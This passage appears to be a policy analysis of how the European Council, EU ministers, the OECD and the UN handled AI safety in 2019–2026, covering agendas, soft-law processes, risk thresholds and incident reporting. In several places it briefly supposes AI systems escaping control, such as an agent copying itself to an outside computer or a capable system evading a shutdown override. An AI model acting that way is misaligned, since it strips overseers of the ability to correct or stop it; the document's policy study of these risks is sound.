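Costa presented AI as the subject of the meeting in his invitation, *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026* (2026). Ireland had already held an International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October, with chief executives and investors among the guests. Costa's programme was more balanced than that of the summit, which dealt with "the opportunities for future application of artificial intelligence" (Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU, *International AI Summit*).

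Infobae's *La UE debatirá en Dublín cómo impulsar su economía con la IA* (2026) reports that the meeting was to start at ten in the morning. Arthur Mensch of Mistral would speak first, about Europe's place in the global industry and how to reduce its dependence on others. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton would follow with a talk on safety. Each topic would have its own discussion, and the 27 leaders would then discuss next steps over lunch without their guests.

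But risks specific to frontier models were a fraction of Hinton's half. Costa's letter, which Interfax-Ukraine's *Голова Євроради запросив європейських лідерів на неформальний саміт ЄС з штучного інтелекту* quotes at length, assigned that half fundamental rights, child protection, democratic institutions, the social model, market concentration and security.

Costa's preparatory note to the leaders and the results the European Council published afterwards lean further towards competitiveness. The table compares the two texts as Infocom and Arab 48's *قمة أوروبية تبحث تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واستثمارات بـ500 مليار يورو* (2026) describe them.

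| Subject | Costa's preparatory note | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | Computing power, advanced models, chips, cloud services and AI software | Secure supply chains and fewer foreign suppliers |
| Money | European investors often cannot fund large, risky projects, so foreign ones do | More public and private investment; clean, affordable energy |
| Use of AI | Small firms; public-sector demand as support for a European market | Faster use by companies and public administrations |
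| Work | Jobs that disappear and jobs that change | A main subject of the 2027 Social Summit |
| Rights and democracy | Disinformation, foreign interference, privacy, discrimination | Fundamental rights, children's rights, democratic processes, concentrated market power |
| Security and safety | Cyber risks to critical infrastructure and essential services | Cybersecurity; international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems |

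Neither outlet mentions loss of control in its account of the note, but according to von der Leyen, Hinton raised it at the meeting.

The commitments leaned more towards industry than the topics did. Von der Leyen said the EU was mobilising about €30 billion for seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for advanced AI, and promised to bring a financing proposal to the leaders' next discussion. She had also appointed a special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Snabe, whose first results were due within two weeks (The Brussels Times). On safety, Costa named the G7, the G20 and the United Nations as places where the EU could promote international standards, and said clear supervision was a condition for public trust. The published accounts mention no funding or deadline for these safety aims.

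Even the competitiveness plans were uncertain. The gigafactories had not got going because governments were fighting over the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, according to The Indian Express' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit*. The leaders had not come to Dublin to make immediate decisions.

After talks between US envoys and the Russian president in Moscow, Ukraine became the meeting's second major subject and took up some of its time. Euronews published *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders' first AI summit* (2026) at least three hours before the leaders sat down. A subject that affects the survival of a neighbouring state will usually displace one whose worst effects are still disputed, which limits how much putting frontier AI on an agenda can achieve.

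Earlier that week, Hinton had attended lectures in Toronto by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center. Christiano said there was a high risk of AI taking control within three years. Hinton said that he had been expecting systems smarter than people within ten years, that Christiano thought they could arrive within 18 months, and that he would tell the leaders this on Friday, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*, citing The Telegraph. One researcher's alarming forecast could therefore reach 27 heads of government within days, without any minister's adviser first asking about the later dates that many of Christiano's colleagues would give.

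The leaders repeated a milder version afterwards. Irish prime minister Micheál Martin said Hinton had strongly advocated global governance and regulation, and had called Europe the bastion of AI regulation. Von der Leyen mentioned the "enormous risks" of runaway AI and compared frontier models to medicines, which companies must test intensively before people can use them. Neither leader gives a date for the danger in the remarks quoted in McCurry's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*. They seem to have repeated the part of Hinton's message that fitted what the EU was already doing.

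Costa's approach to AI may have changed between July and November. In July, his public remarks were about sovereignty, investment, learning, ethics and minors. On 3 November he wrote on X that leaders would also discuss how the EU could "contribute to international cooperation on AI governance" (The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week*), and he gave half the programme to one of the best-known people warning about AI. The Hugging Face attack, Amodei's essay and von der Leyen's speech all came in the intervening months.

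The incidents are the most plausible cause of this shift, partly because they also led to several of the other possible causes. Company heads asked for incident reporting after an incident, and Finland and Estonia wrote about incidents. But the MEPs had asked for a debate on safety in June, so Costa might have invited somebody like Hinton anyway.

### The ministers' meeting of 1 December

Less than three weeks later, AI safety was on the telecom ministers' agenda in Brussels, along with several other digital files. Their positions on AI safety differed more than the calls for unity suggested, according to Newsbomb (again relaying Politico) and, on Greece's position, Newsit.

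| Speaker | Position |
|---|---|
| Hungary: Zoltán Tanács | The EU should speak with one voice and push for an international agreement |
| France: Anne Le Hénanff | Europe should play an important part in creating a framework, even if other regions consider AI safety their own business |
| Estonia: Liisa Pakosta | AI-driven propaganda and autonomous weapons need a global understanding |
| Greece: Dimitris Papastergiou | The EU should test safeguards itself, with computing power from its AI Factories |
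| Poland: Dariusz Standerski | Legislation is not the solution; invest in cybersecurity and automated responses |
| Germany: Karsten Wildberger | Take the companies' calls for a slowdown seriously, but the decision is not Europe's to make |
| Commission: Henna Virkkunen | Strengthen cybersecurity and coordinate closely with industry |

Hungary, France and Estonia all sought international solutions, though an agreement on autonomous weapons would differ greatly from one on evaluators in laboratories. France's tone has changed since 2023, when it opposed binding rules on models, but its policy may not have, because an international "framework" could easily be voluntary.

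Greece made the most practical proposal. Papastergiou wanted the AI Office to use the AI Factories, existing European supercomputing sites that serve researchers and start-ups, to check safeguards without relying on companies' assurances. The Commission's advisers had recommended independent evaluation two weeks earlier. Greece may have taken the idea from them or from Hungary's October paper, or come up with it independently.

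Wildberger argued that Europe is not in a position to decide whether to slow down the most advanced models because it is still trying to catch up with them. This is fair about who would have to slow down, but it understates what Europe can do about models that companies want to sell there. The AI Act already applies to those models, as Virkkunen pointed out after the meeting. Standerski's position is harder to dispute on cyberattacks, because better cyber defences help no matter who builds the attacking model. They would do much less about biological misuse or about a model that its own developer cannot control.

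Amodei had published another essay a few days before, repeating his call for a slowdown and proposing legislation. Tanács said on his way in that governments have to act if even one head of a frontier laboratory publishes such an essay, and he told the Hungarian news agency MTI that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough. Anthropic had also announced that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the equations underlying two standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to protect data from future quantum computers. Virkkunen cited this as a reason for Europe to be very strong in cybersecurity.

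The essay probably did not cause the debate, though these remarks make it look that way. Governments normally had to request agenda items by 15 November, before the essay came out. The presidency could have added AI safety at short notice, but it was more likely on the agenda already because of Hungary's paper or the leaders' discussion in Dublin. In that case, the essay gave ministers something to say about AI safety when reporters asked.

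## How the OECD makes non-binding rules

The ministers who called for international solutions on AI in December 2026 could build on the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in 2019 and better known as the AI Principles. The Recommendation is a good case for checking whether non-binding texts matter, because the AI Act's definition of an AI system matches the OECD's almost word for word.

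### What an OECD recommendation is

An OECD recommendation is a non-binding text addressed to governments and adopted by the OECD Council, where every member has a seat. A note attached to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes recommendations as political commitments, which each government that accepts them is expected to do its best to carry out. Non-members can accept them too, and the OECD calls all governments that accept a recommendation its "Adherents".

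A treaty legally binds the states that join it, and a "decision" by the OECD Council binds every member that does not abstain. The Council uses decisions for matters such as certifying seeds that farmers buy from abroad, but has not used one for AI.

A technical standard specifies how to build or test something in enough detail for an auditor to check the result. The AI Act's harmonised standards are technical standards. The OECD also calls its own legal instruments "standards", but the AI Principles are far too general to serve the same purpose. A think-tank report commits only its authors. The OECD's staff also publish reports, which do not necessarily reflect the official views of its members. So a headline that "the OECD" wants something may mean that 38 governments agreed on it or that a few staff analysts recommended it.

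The OECD had almost 270 legal instruments in force in spring 2024, according to its annual update (OECD, 2024). The Council adopted or revised 16 instruments in the year before the update and another 15 in the year after it.

### What one objecting member can do

The OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) gives each member one vote and requires "mutual agreement of all the Members" for both decisions and recommendations. Members can unanimously agree to depart from this rule in special cases. If a member abstains, the decision or recommendation still applies to the others.

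Suppose 37 OECD members want to recommend that AI developers report serious incidents within three days, but the 38th, home to several large developers, does not. If it objects, there will be no recommendation. If it abstains, the recommendation can pass but won't apply to the country where most of the incidents would happen. It can also negotiate weaker wording, so that "within three days" becomes "in a timely manner, as appropriate".

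The last outcome is probably the most common, because a country that blocks a text today will want the others' support for something else next month. It is also the hardest to detect afterwards, since the published recommendation does not show what the delegates took out. Delegates in this setting could easily make what Bachrach and Baratz call "nondecisions", which would be hard to prove.

### From the work programme to the Council

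The OECD plans its work in two-year programmes, each with a budget. Committees propose projects and the Council approves them. Members share the general expenses on an agreed scale, and governments can also make voluntary contributions, often for a particular project. A government that wants the OECD to study AI incidents can help pay for the study instead of waiting for other members to consider it a priority. The time for an outsider to bring a new subject to a friendly ministry is when projects are being proposed and funded.

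The secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, then gathers evidence and writes a draft. The Convention forbids the staff to take instructions from any government, but they still need information, so a researcher with good data can help them without holding any official status. Since February 2020 the OECD has run an informal network of AI experts from government, business, universities and civil society. These experts, including the group on AI futures covered in the next section, advise the OECD but do not approve texts.

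The draft goes to the Working Party on AI Governance, which the OECD set up in 2022. National officials review it there on instructions from their capitals. France's instructions come from the SGAE. The working party sends the draft to the Digital Policy Committee, which proposes it to the Council. An outsider who objects to a sentence has to persuade a delegation to raise the objection, which is usually easier in the delegation's capital than at the OECD in Paris.

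Most of a text is normally settled before it reaches the Council. In 2023, for example, the Digital Policy Committee approved a new definition of an AI system on 16 October, and the Council adopted it on 8 November.

Four recognised advisory bodies can comment on drafts and take part in committee discussions, but they cannot block a text because they are not members. Business at OECD (also known as BIAC) represents employers and the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) represents unions, both across all of the OECD's work. The Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) and the Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC) deal with digital policy.

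Business at OECD also has access above committee level. In trade policy, for example, it takes part in the annual meetings of ministers, according to its *Why the OECD Matters*. On AI, it mostly asks for measures that would make the technology easier to use and sell. In *Business Perspectives on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it asks for proportionate rules that build on existing law, are compatible across countries and let data cross borders. It also supports shared tools for evaluating risks, and clear expectations for security testing and incident response. But the paper's nine priority areas for OECD action, which include trade, healthcare and agriculture, do not include the risks of the most capable models. Most of the companies Business at OECD represents presumably use AI rather than develop it.

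### How the AI Principles were written

In May 2018 the OECD's digital committee agreed to form an expert group to work out what a set of AI principles should contain. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD has published the list of its 55 members:

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| National delegations (23 countries) | 31 |
| European Commission | 2 |
| Business (BIAC) | 4 |
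| Trade unions (TUAC) | 2 |
| Civil society (CSISAC) | 2 |
| Technical community (ITAC) | 1 |
| Invited experts | 13 |

The invited experts included Verity Harding of DeepMind and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Five of the 13 came from companies (one of whom also headed a research institute), five from universities or a public research institute, two from non-profit groups and one from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Counting BIAC's seats, nine people came from business, compared with four from civil society and two from the unions. An outsider was more likely to get in by personal invitation than through official recognition, because the four advisory bodies had only nine seats between them.

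National delegations and the Commission supplied 60% of the expert group's members, so its name is slightly misleading. Some delegations sent academics, though, and both of Japan's members were professors. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both the group and the committee that would receive its work.

This overlap probably helped the text get approved. The committee approved a draft on 14–15 March 2019, only weeks after the group's last meeting, and ministers adopted it in the Council on 22 May. The process took about a year, whereas the AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

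The Recommendation has five principles for everyone involved with AI: inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. It also gives governments five recommendations, which cover research, infrastructure, regulation, skills and international cooperation.

In June 2019 the G20 leaders "welcomed" a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD text. China and Russia belong to the G20 but not to the OECD, so the wording gained some support from governments that had no vote on it. But welcoming a text is weaker than adhering to it. By December 2023, 46 countries had adhered to the Recommendation, according to a report to the OECD Council (OECD, 2024). These were the 38 OECD members and eight others, including Brazil, Singapore and Ukraine. Russia and the United Arab Emirates had not adhered, though both had sent people to the expert group.

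### What the 2024 revision changed on safety

The original Recommendation already called for AI systems to be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives, as Digital Watch's *OECD Council adopts AI recommendations* noted. On 3 May 2024, ministers added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". That phrase covers a system that does something its operators did not want even though nobody has misused it, so the Recommendation now comes closer to addressing concerns about loss of control.

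The revision also covers intentional misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose. Under the revised text, AI developers, suppliers and users should cooperate on managing risks. The revision also moves the passages on risk management and traceability from the safety principle to the accountability principle.

The shutdown clause applies to a film recommender as much as to a frontier model. Under it, mechanisms should be in place "as appropriate", with no test that a developer could fail. The clause also rests on the assumption that an override will work once built, but part of the concern about frontier AI is that a capable system might evade one.

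The OECD prepared the revision quickly. Members of the working party received a questionnaire in December 2023, and the report proposing the changes is dated 24 April 2024, nine days before ministers adopted them. The next review may take much longer. The committee has to report on the Recommendation within five years of its revision and at least every ten years after that, while the most capable models change several times a year.

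### The argument that soft law matters

The case for soft law has three premises:

1. OECD members agree on words in a non-binding text.
2. Legislators copy those words into law.
3. The law binds companies and public bodies.

If all three premises hold, anyone who helps write the non-binding text also helps write the law. The first is clearly true of the AI Principles, and the third is true of the AI Act, provided the authorities enforce it. The second needs more support, because it holds only if legislators took the words from the OECD rather than arriving at them independently, and if the copied words affect what the law does.

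The OECD can cite many cases of others borrowing from its work on AI. Its 2024 report says that the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI adopted its updated definition, and that Britain and Israel have national principles that reflect its own. On its website, the OECD also lists the United States and the United Nations as users of the definition. It has an interest in making these claims. The report also found that 41 Adherents had national AI strategies, and that most of these covered subjects in the Principles, such as research and skills. This is much weaker evidence of influence, since most governments would want to fund AI research without the OECD's advice.

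### Testing it on the definition of an AI system

The definition is the best test because both texts and the earlier drafts of the AI Act are public. The table shows where each part of the final Act's wording had appeared before.

| Final AI Act | OECD, 2019 | Earlier EU drafts | OECD, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Same | Parliament, June 2023 | Same |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Same | Parliament, June 2023 | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
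| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Absent | Absent | Systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | "human-defined objectives" | Parliament, June 2023 | Same |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Absent | Similar idea in the Council's position, December 2022 | Same |
| "content" as one kind of output | Absent | Commission, 2021; Council, 2022 | Same |
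| "physical or virtual environments" | "real or virtual environments" | Parliament, June 2023 | Same |

The definition in the final Act is very close to the OECD's 2023 text. The main difference is that the OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence about how systems vary, while the Act puts both inside the definition. This leaves slightly more room for legal dispute, because a company could claim that its program has no autonomy and so falls outside the law.

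The OECD deserves less credit in light of the earlier drafts. Four of the seven elements appeared, at least in substance, in an EU draft before the OECD added them to its definition. Two more go back to the OECD's 2019 text, which Parliament had evidently used. Only adaptiveness seems to have come in with the 2023 revision. In its annual update, the OECD acknowledges that one aim of the revision was broad alignment with rules then being written elsewhere, including in the EU.

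Even the dates do not show who influenced whom. The Commission and most EU governments take part in the OECD's work, so officials could have shared drafts in both directions, and members of Parliament may have seen OECD proposals months before November. It is safe to conclude only that the two groups wrote the definition partly together.

The OECD probably had some influence on the AI Act's definition of AI. The Commission's 2021 proposal had defined AI as software built with any of a list of techniques, while the final Act follows the OECD's approach of describing what a system does. The OECD's revised definition came four weeks before the last trilogue opened, and the OECD itself wrote of a "window of opportunity". The revision gave exhausted negotiators a wording that the United States and Japan had already accepted, and the Act's preamble says that the definition should be closely aligned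 with the work of international organisations.

The wording borrowed from the OECD makes little difference for frontier AI, though, because a chatbot built on a frontier model would count as an AI system under any of these drafts. The developer's duties depend on the Act's separate definition of a general-purpose AI model and on the 10²⁵ threshold, neither of which comes from the Recommendation. The OECD's shutdown clause also did not inspire the Act's rule that people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to stop it, because the Commission had already proposed that rule in 2021.

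### Do governments sign only what costs them nothing?

A sceptic would say that governments accept these texts because they can ignore them. Instituto Talanoa's *Enhancing Brazil's environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023), a brief on how well countries follow OECD instruments, notes that the OECD has no sanctions and relies on peer pressure. Requiring consensus makes the problem worse, since a member that expected a text to be burdensome would object or water it down. The OECD's evidence that members follow its recommendations comes largely from what the members tell it.

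One reply is that a non-binding text can still have serious consequences later. The definition of November 2023 imposed no obligations, but by the following summer nearly the same words determined which products fell under a law with large fines. Countries that want to join the OECD, such as Romania, also have less freedom to ignore its texts, because the OECD assesses candidates against all its legal instruments.

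The reply works well for definitions, where governments want a common answer and mostly don't mind which one. It works badly for duties that would hurt a particular member, such as Hungary's proposal to make independent evaluators compulsory at frontier companies. The United States could block an OECD recommendation on this, or abstain and leave it to apply to the other 37 members, which have hardly any frontier developers.

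## The OECD's work on frontier AI risks

The OECD convenes and surveys experts on frontier AI, defines what counts as an AI incident, and collects reports in which companies describe how they manage risk. Most of this work does not lead to recommendations, but any government can use it in its own decisions. There is little evidence that governments have done so, and most of that evidence concerns meetings and discussion papers rather than rules.

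### The Expert Group on AI Futures

On 20 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the OECD held an expert discussion on future risks from AI. According to the OECD (2023), the participants talked about milestones towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks.

In July 2023 the OECD announced a standing Expert Group on AI Futures with three co-chairs. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long argued that people could lose control of advanced AI. Francesca Rossi leads IBM's work on AI ethics. Michael Schönstein is a German official who worked at a policy lab on digital work when the group started and had moved to the Federal Chancellery by September. The co-chairs and OECD staff propose the topics for each meeting, according to the OECD's concept note, so they control most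 of the group's agenda.

Germany was also connected to this work through its labour ministry, which supported an OECD programme on AI and work. The concept note lists a report for that programme among the group's planned outputs. This is a small example of how a government can use voluntary funding to advance a subject at the OECD. It shows agenda-setting at most, and the programme was more about jobs and productivity than frontier risk.

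By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members. In an announcement published by the OECD, the co-chairs say the members come from governments, large and small companies, universities and civil society, and were chosen partly for their differing positions on current debates. The announcement doesn't break down the membership by sector or country, so counting the members who work for AI developers requires going through the membership list name by name.

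The group meets under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The OECD then publishes a summary without attributing members' remarks. This probably lets officials, and company employees who disagree with their employers, speak more freely. But the rule makes influence hard to trace. In June 2024, for example, one participant said that big technology companies often drive discussions of AGI to help secure funding. Readers cannot tell whether the speaker was a competitor, an academic or a civil servant, which would be useful to know.

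### How a survey became ten risks

The group's best-known product is the OECD's November 2024 report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*. It grew out of a survey that began in August 2023, in which members scored 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 possible policies. Staff had compiled these items from research and earlier discussions, and members had commented on the draft list.

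According to the OECD's summary of the group's second meeting, members gave each item two marks from 0 to 10. The importance mark combined the size of a possible effect with its probability, and a 10 meant that no issue mattered more to governments. The actionability mark measured how much a group of like-minded governments could achieve over the next 10 to 20 years, assuming they had the political will. The staff calculated the variance of the answers, which shows how much the members disagreed.

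The two marks sorted the items into four categories. An item that was important and easy to act on was a "policy opportunity", and one that was important but hard to act on needed "heightened attention". Minor items that were easy to act on were "nice to haves", and the rest were "not high priority". Members worried that readers would mistake low actionability for low priority, and asked the OECD to make the difference clear.

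When the staff chose themes for the group's scenarios, they took the items in the top 20% for importance that were also in the top half for actionability. This step would have excluded a risk that everyone considered grave if nobody knew how to reduce it.

The OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that in the 2023 survey, some members rated loss of control among the most important risks and others rated it among the least important. Such disagreement can lower a risk's place in a ranking based on average scores. If five of ten experts give a risk a 10 and the other five give it a 1, its average is 5.5, so it ranks below a risk to which all ten give a 6, which on the OECD's scale means important but not among the most important. The variance would reveal the split (20.25 for the first risk, zero for the second), but a list of ten priorities doesn't show it.

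The staff based the final selection on research and the group's discussions as well as the survey. By June 2024 the lists had shrunk slightly, to 38 risks and 66 policies. The table compares members' views in 2023 with the ten risks in *AI's potential futures*, the OECD's own summary of the report.

| Risk | Survey results, 2023 | Place in the published list |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Rated among both the most and the least important | No entry of its own |
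| AI whose objectives differ from what people want | Lack of robust methods to prevent this rated among the most important risks | 4th |
| Misuse | Frequent misuse by malicious actors was a theme for the scenarios | Cyberattacks 1st, manipulation and disinformation 2nd |
| A race that makes developers neglect safety | A theme for the scenarios | 3rd |
| Concentration of power | A theme for the scenarios | 5th |

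The OECD does not call the order a ranking, so the positions may mean little, and the wording probably matters more. The entry on misaligned objectives gives the example of a program that repeats past discrimination when screening job applicants, then mentions "possible catastrophic consequences" in passing. People who disagree about loss of control could all accept this wording, but a minister's adviser who read only the headings would not learn that some of the experts had put loss of control at the top. Biological misuse has no entry either.

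Even so, the list is closer to frontier risk than what governments were saying at the time. G7 members told the OECD in 2023 that they saw disinformation, intellectual property infringement and privacy breaches as the major near-term threats from generative AI. The experts added misaligned objectives and racing between developers. If governments later took up those descriptions, the group may deserve some of the credit, although the Bletchley summit and many others were also spreading them.

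The OECD's published list leaves out one of the policies the experts favoured most, controlled training and deployment of high-risk models. In the 2023 survey, members agreed that it was among the most important policies, along with liability rules and "red lines" that prohibit certain uses. In the summer of 2024, the OECD still described controlled development and deployment as one of the most important actions. Its summary of the final ten puts liability first and red lines second, and the entry closest to controlled training recommends risk management throughout a system's life.

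Controlled training would have constrained frontier developers more than almost any other policy on the list. Government delegates on the OECD's AI working party were due to review the draft before publication, so one of them may have objected to it. The staff may equally have merged it into a broader heading when they reduced 66 policies to ten. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was a nondecision or ordinary editing without seeing the drafts.

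The clearest example of governments using the group's work involves its scenarios rather than its list. According to the OECD's summary of the November 2024 meeting, Schönstein said as co-chair that the scenarios had been a key input to the OECD's Global Strategy Group, where senior officials from member countries had discussed the future of global AI governance. Schönstein has an interest in his own group's success, though, and the summary does not link the discussion to any later government decision.

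### AGI, agents and the group's later work

According to the OECD's summary, in June 2024 several members wanted the group to examine what governments should do if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner. Several others thought that AGI already got too much attention from both pessimists and optimists. One member proposed studying "mediocre futures", in which a few capabilities improve dramatically while familiar faults remain, such as language models making things up. Another suggested starting from the risks with the best evidence. That is sensible for most policy problems, but it would always postpone work on a risk that depends on systems nobody has built yet.

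Daniel Faggella, who runs the business research firm Emerj, attended the November meeting. In Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (2024), he reported that most participants hesitated to make loss of control a near-term focus. This is one person's impression, and the OECD's summary of the meeting does not mention such a majority, but his account broadly fits the published list.

The members answered the survey in 2023, so the report is now mostly useful as a record of what experts thought then. It describes highly autonomous systems largely as a future possibility, but by July 2026 an AI agent had been involved in an attack on a real company.

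Yuko Harayama, who headed an expert support centre in Tokyo, presented three proposals for 2025, covering a framework for classifying AI agents, red lines in high-risk industries, and ways of designing AI to be safe from the start. Members were most interested in new scenarios, because they thought their group could produce these better than others could. They wanted one set on how AI capabilities might develop and another on how AI might affect particular sectors, such as healthcare and education. In early 2026 the OECD published a set on capabilities, with paths to 2030 that range from stalled to accelerating progress.

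### The consultation on risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a value, fixed in advance, that triggers a response when an AI system crosses it. The AI Act's 10²⁵ operations is one example. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and 16 companies promised to set thresholds for advanced AI, but they did not settle what the thresholds should measure or who should choose them.

The co-chairs suggested the subject to the expert group a month later. One member also proposed asking more academics and civil society experts about it, since companies already gave regular advice. That summer the OECD opened its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2024) and surveyed its wider network of AI experts. The member's proposal may have helped, but the Seoul commitments would probably have led the OECD to the subject anyway.

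The consultation asked whether thresholds based on computing power were appropriate, what else thresholds could be based on, and what should happen when a system exceeds one. Only 45 people contributed. In the survey, 166 experts rated their agreement with 98 statements. According to the *Survey on Thresholds for Advanced AI Systems*, they generally agreed that several parties should set thresholds together and that different types of threshold should serve different purposes. They were divided over how many thresholds there should be, how to set them, and what role training compute should play.

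The last disagreement is awkward for the EU, which had already written a compute threshold into law. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, which is an advantage. But compute measures the resources used to train a model rather than its capabilities, and a smaller model may be more dangerous than a larger one.

When researchers presented the preliminary results in November 2024, members of the futures group compared thresholds to speed limits. A fixed limit makes sense if the danger rises steeply above it, but less so if the danger depends on where and how someone uses the system. Some members also distinguished how much risk a society will tolerate, which is a value judgement, from how much risk a model poses, which has to be measured and for which reliable measurements do not yet exist.

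The UK's AI Safety Institute, soon renamed the AI Security Institute, took part in the next stage. OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* lists it as co-organiser of a session near Paris on 7 February 2025, just before the AI summit there. By then, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had published safety frameworks that set thresholds for unacceptable risk, as OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes. Co-organising the session took the institute's own time, so it is stronger evidence of government interest than attendance would be, but it is not evidence that the OECD's work on thresholds changed British policy.

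There is also little sign that the OECD's work affected rules elsewhere. The EU chose its threshold in 2023, before the OECD sought any views. The United States had a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The OECD's work is more likely to have influenced the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, because its drafters were at work when the preliminary results came out. The final code, published in July 2025, asks each developer to define its own risk tiers and explain them to the AI Office. The experts had not wanted companies to set thresholds alone, so the drafters either followed this advice only in part or reached their solution without it.

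### Incidents and hazards

A government that wants companies to report AI incidents first has to define the term. In May 2024 the OECD defined an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. It defined an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

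If an agent copies itself to an outside computer and its operators shut down the copy before it does anything, the event is a hazard under the OECD's definition because nobody has been harmed. Much of the evidence about loss of control would count as hazards, at least until something goes badly wrong. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers only harm that has occurred. In November 2026, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers asked for Europe to learn from near misses, and the OECD's definition of a hazard offered a starting point.

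The OECD followed this in February 2025 with a common reporting framework, which sets out 29 criteria for describing incidents the same way in every country. This work is one of the clearer examples of the OECD's influence on government. In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious incidents, and named alignment with the OECD's incident work among its aims. But the duty to report comes from the AI Act, and the guidance concerns high-risk uses rather than frontier models. The harms in the OECD's definition also resemble those in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, so the OECD probably also borrowed from the Commission.

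The OECD also runs an AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to find incidents and hazards in news reports. The monitor has shown a steep rise since 2022 in those involving generative AI. The rise may be real, but journalists also became much more interested in AI after ChatGPT, and the totals can change when the OECD adjusts how the software groups articles about the same event.

A more basic limit for frontier AI is that the monitor cannot count internal incidents that companies keep to themselves, and developers often use their most capable models internally before anyone else does. When Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council in September 2026 for better systems to report and classify incidents, the OECD had already published a reporting form, but no OECD rule requires developers to fill it in.

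### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The OECD deals with frontier developers most directly through a questionnaire. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 wanted a way to see whether companies followed the code, so in February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which companies describe their practices. The OECD publishes their answers.

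The questions cover seven areas: how a company identifies and evaluates risks; how it manages them and protects its models from theft; what it tells the public about its systems; how it governs itself internally, including how it handles incidents; how it marks AI-generated content; its research on safety; and its work for the wider public benefit. For example, a company might write that outside specialists try to break its model's safeguards before release, and describe how they do it.

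Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, answered in the first round, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025), which covers the OECD's analysis of the responses. The OECD found that larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones focused on specific risks and often shared information with clients in their contracts.

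These findings are based on companies' own descriptions of their work. A large developer has policy staff who can describe a risk assessment well, while a small one may do similar work without describing it. Companies with little to show can decline to answer, so those that respond probably have better risk practices than average.

The framework does not assign an outside body to check companies' answers. If a company reports that it tests every major model for dangerous capabilities, readers cannot tell from its answer how long the tests took, whether the model failed any of them, or whether the company released it anyway. The framework is now at version 2.0 and is still voluntary, according to *Projects*, a list of work by the OECD analyst Eunseo Dana Choi.

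The G7 governments asked for this information, and regulators could use it too. An AI Office official could compare a developer's public answers with the confidential documents the developer must provide under the AI Act, and ask about any differences. Neither the AI Office nor any developer has said publicly that an official has done this. For now, the framework is most likely to affect the companies, because it is harder for them to quietly drop a promise they have published.

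### The merger with the Global Partnership on AI

When the expert group first met, one concern was that developing countries would have to adopt OECD standards without helping to make them (OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023)). A merger the following year partly addressed this. Canada, France and 13 other founding members had launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2020 to bring governments and experts together on practical projects. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI under the GPAI name (OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page).

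The partnership started with 44 countries: the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The six non-members take part in the partnership's AI work on an equal footing with OECD members. India already had a say in GPAI's projects as a founding member, and the partnership added a part in the OECD's own work on AI. But the six have no vote in the OECD Council, which still adopts any recommendation.

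The merger also gave governments more control over the experts. The futures group had mostly chosen its own subjects with the OECD's staff. In November 2024, the group and GPAI's member governments were both reviewing the proposed projects for 2025, and Schönstein announced that future studies would follow priorities identified by both. Projects that governments help choose are more likely to reach someone who can act on them, but less likely to cover subjects governments would rather not discuss.

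Members of the futures group were more worried about duplication, because GPAI already had many projects under way. The larger partnership still did not include China, which has a seat at the United Nations.

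## The UN General Assembly and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

China, the United States, Estonia and Tuvalu each have one vote in the UN General Assembly. In August 2025 the Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all 193 member states. The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026. Frontier risk was a small part of the agenda, largely because most governments had come to discuss other issues.

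### What a General Assembly resolution can do

Like an OECD recommendation, a General Assembly resolution does not normally bind states. It does not directly bind companies either, so a resolution on incident reporting would give OpenAI no new legal duty.

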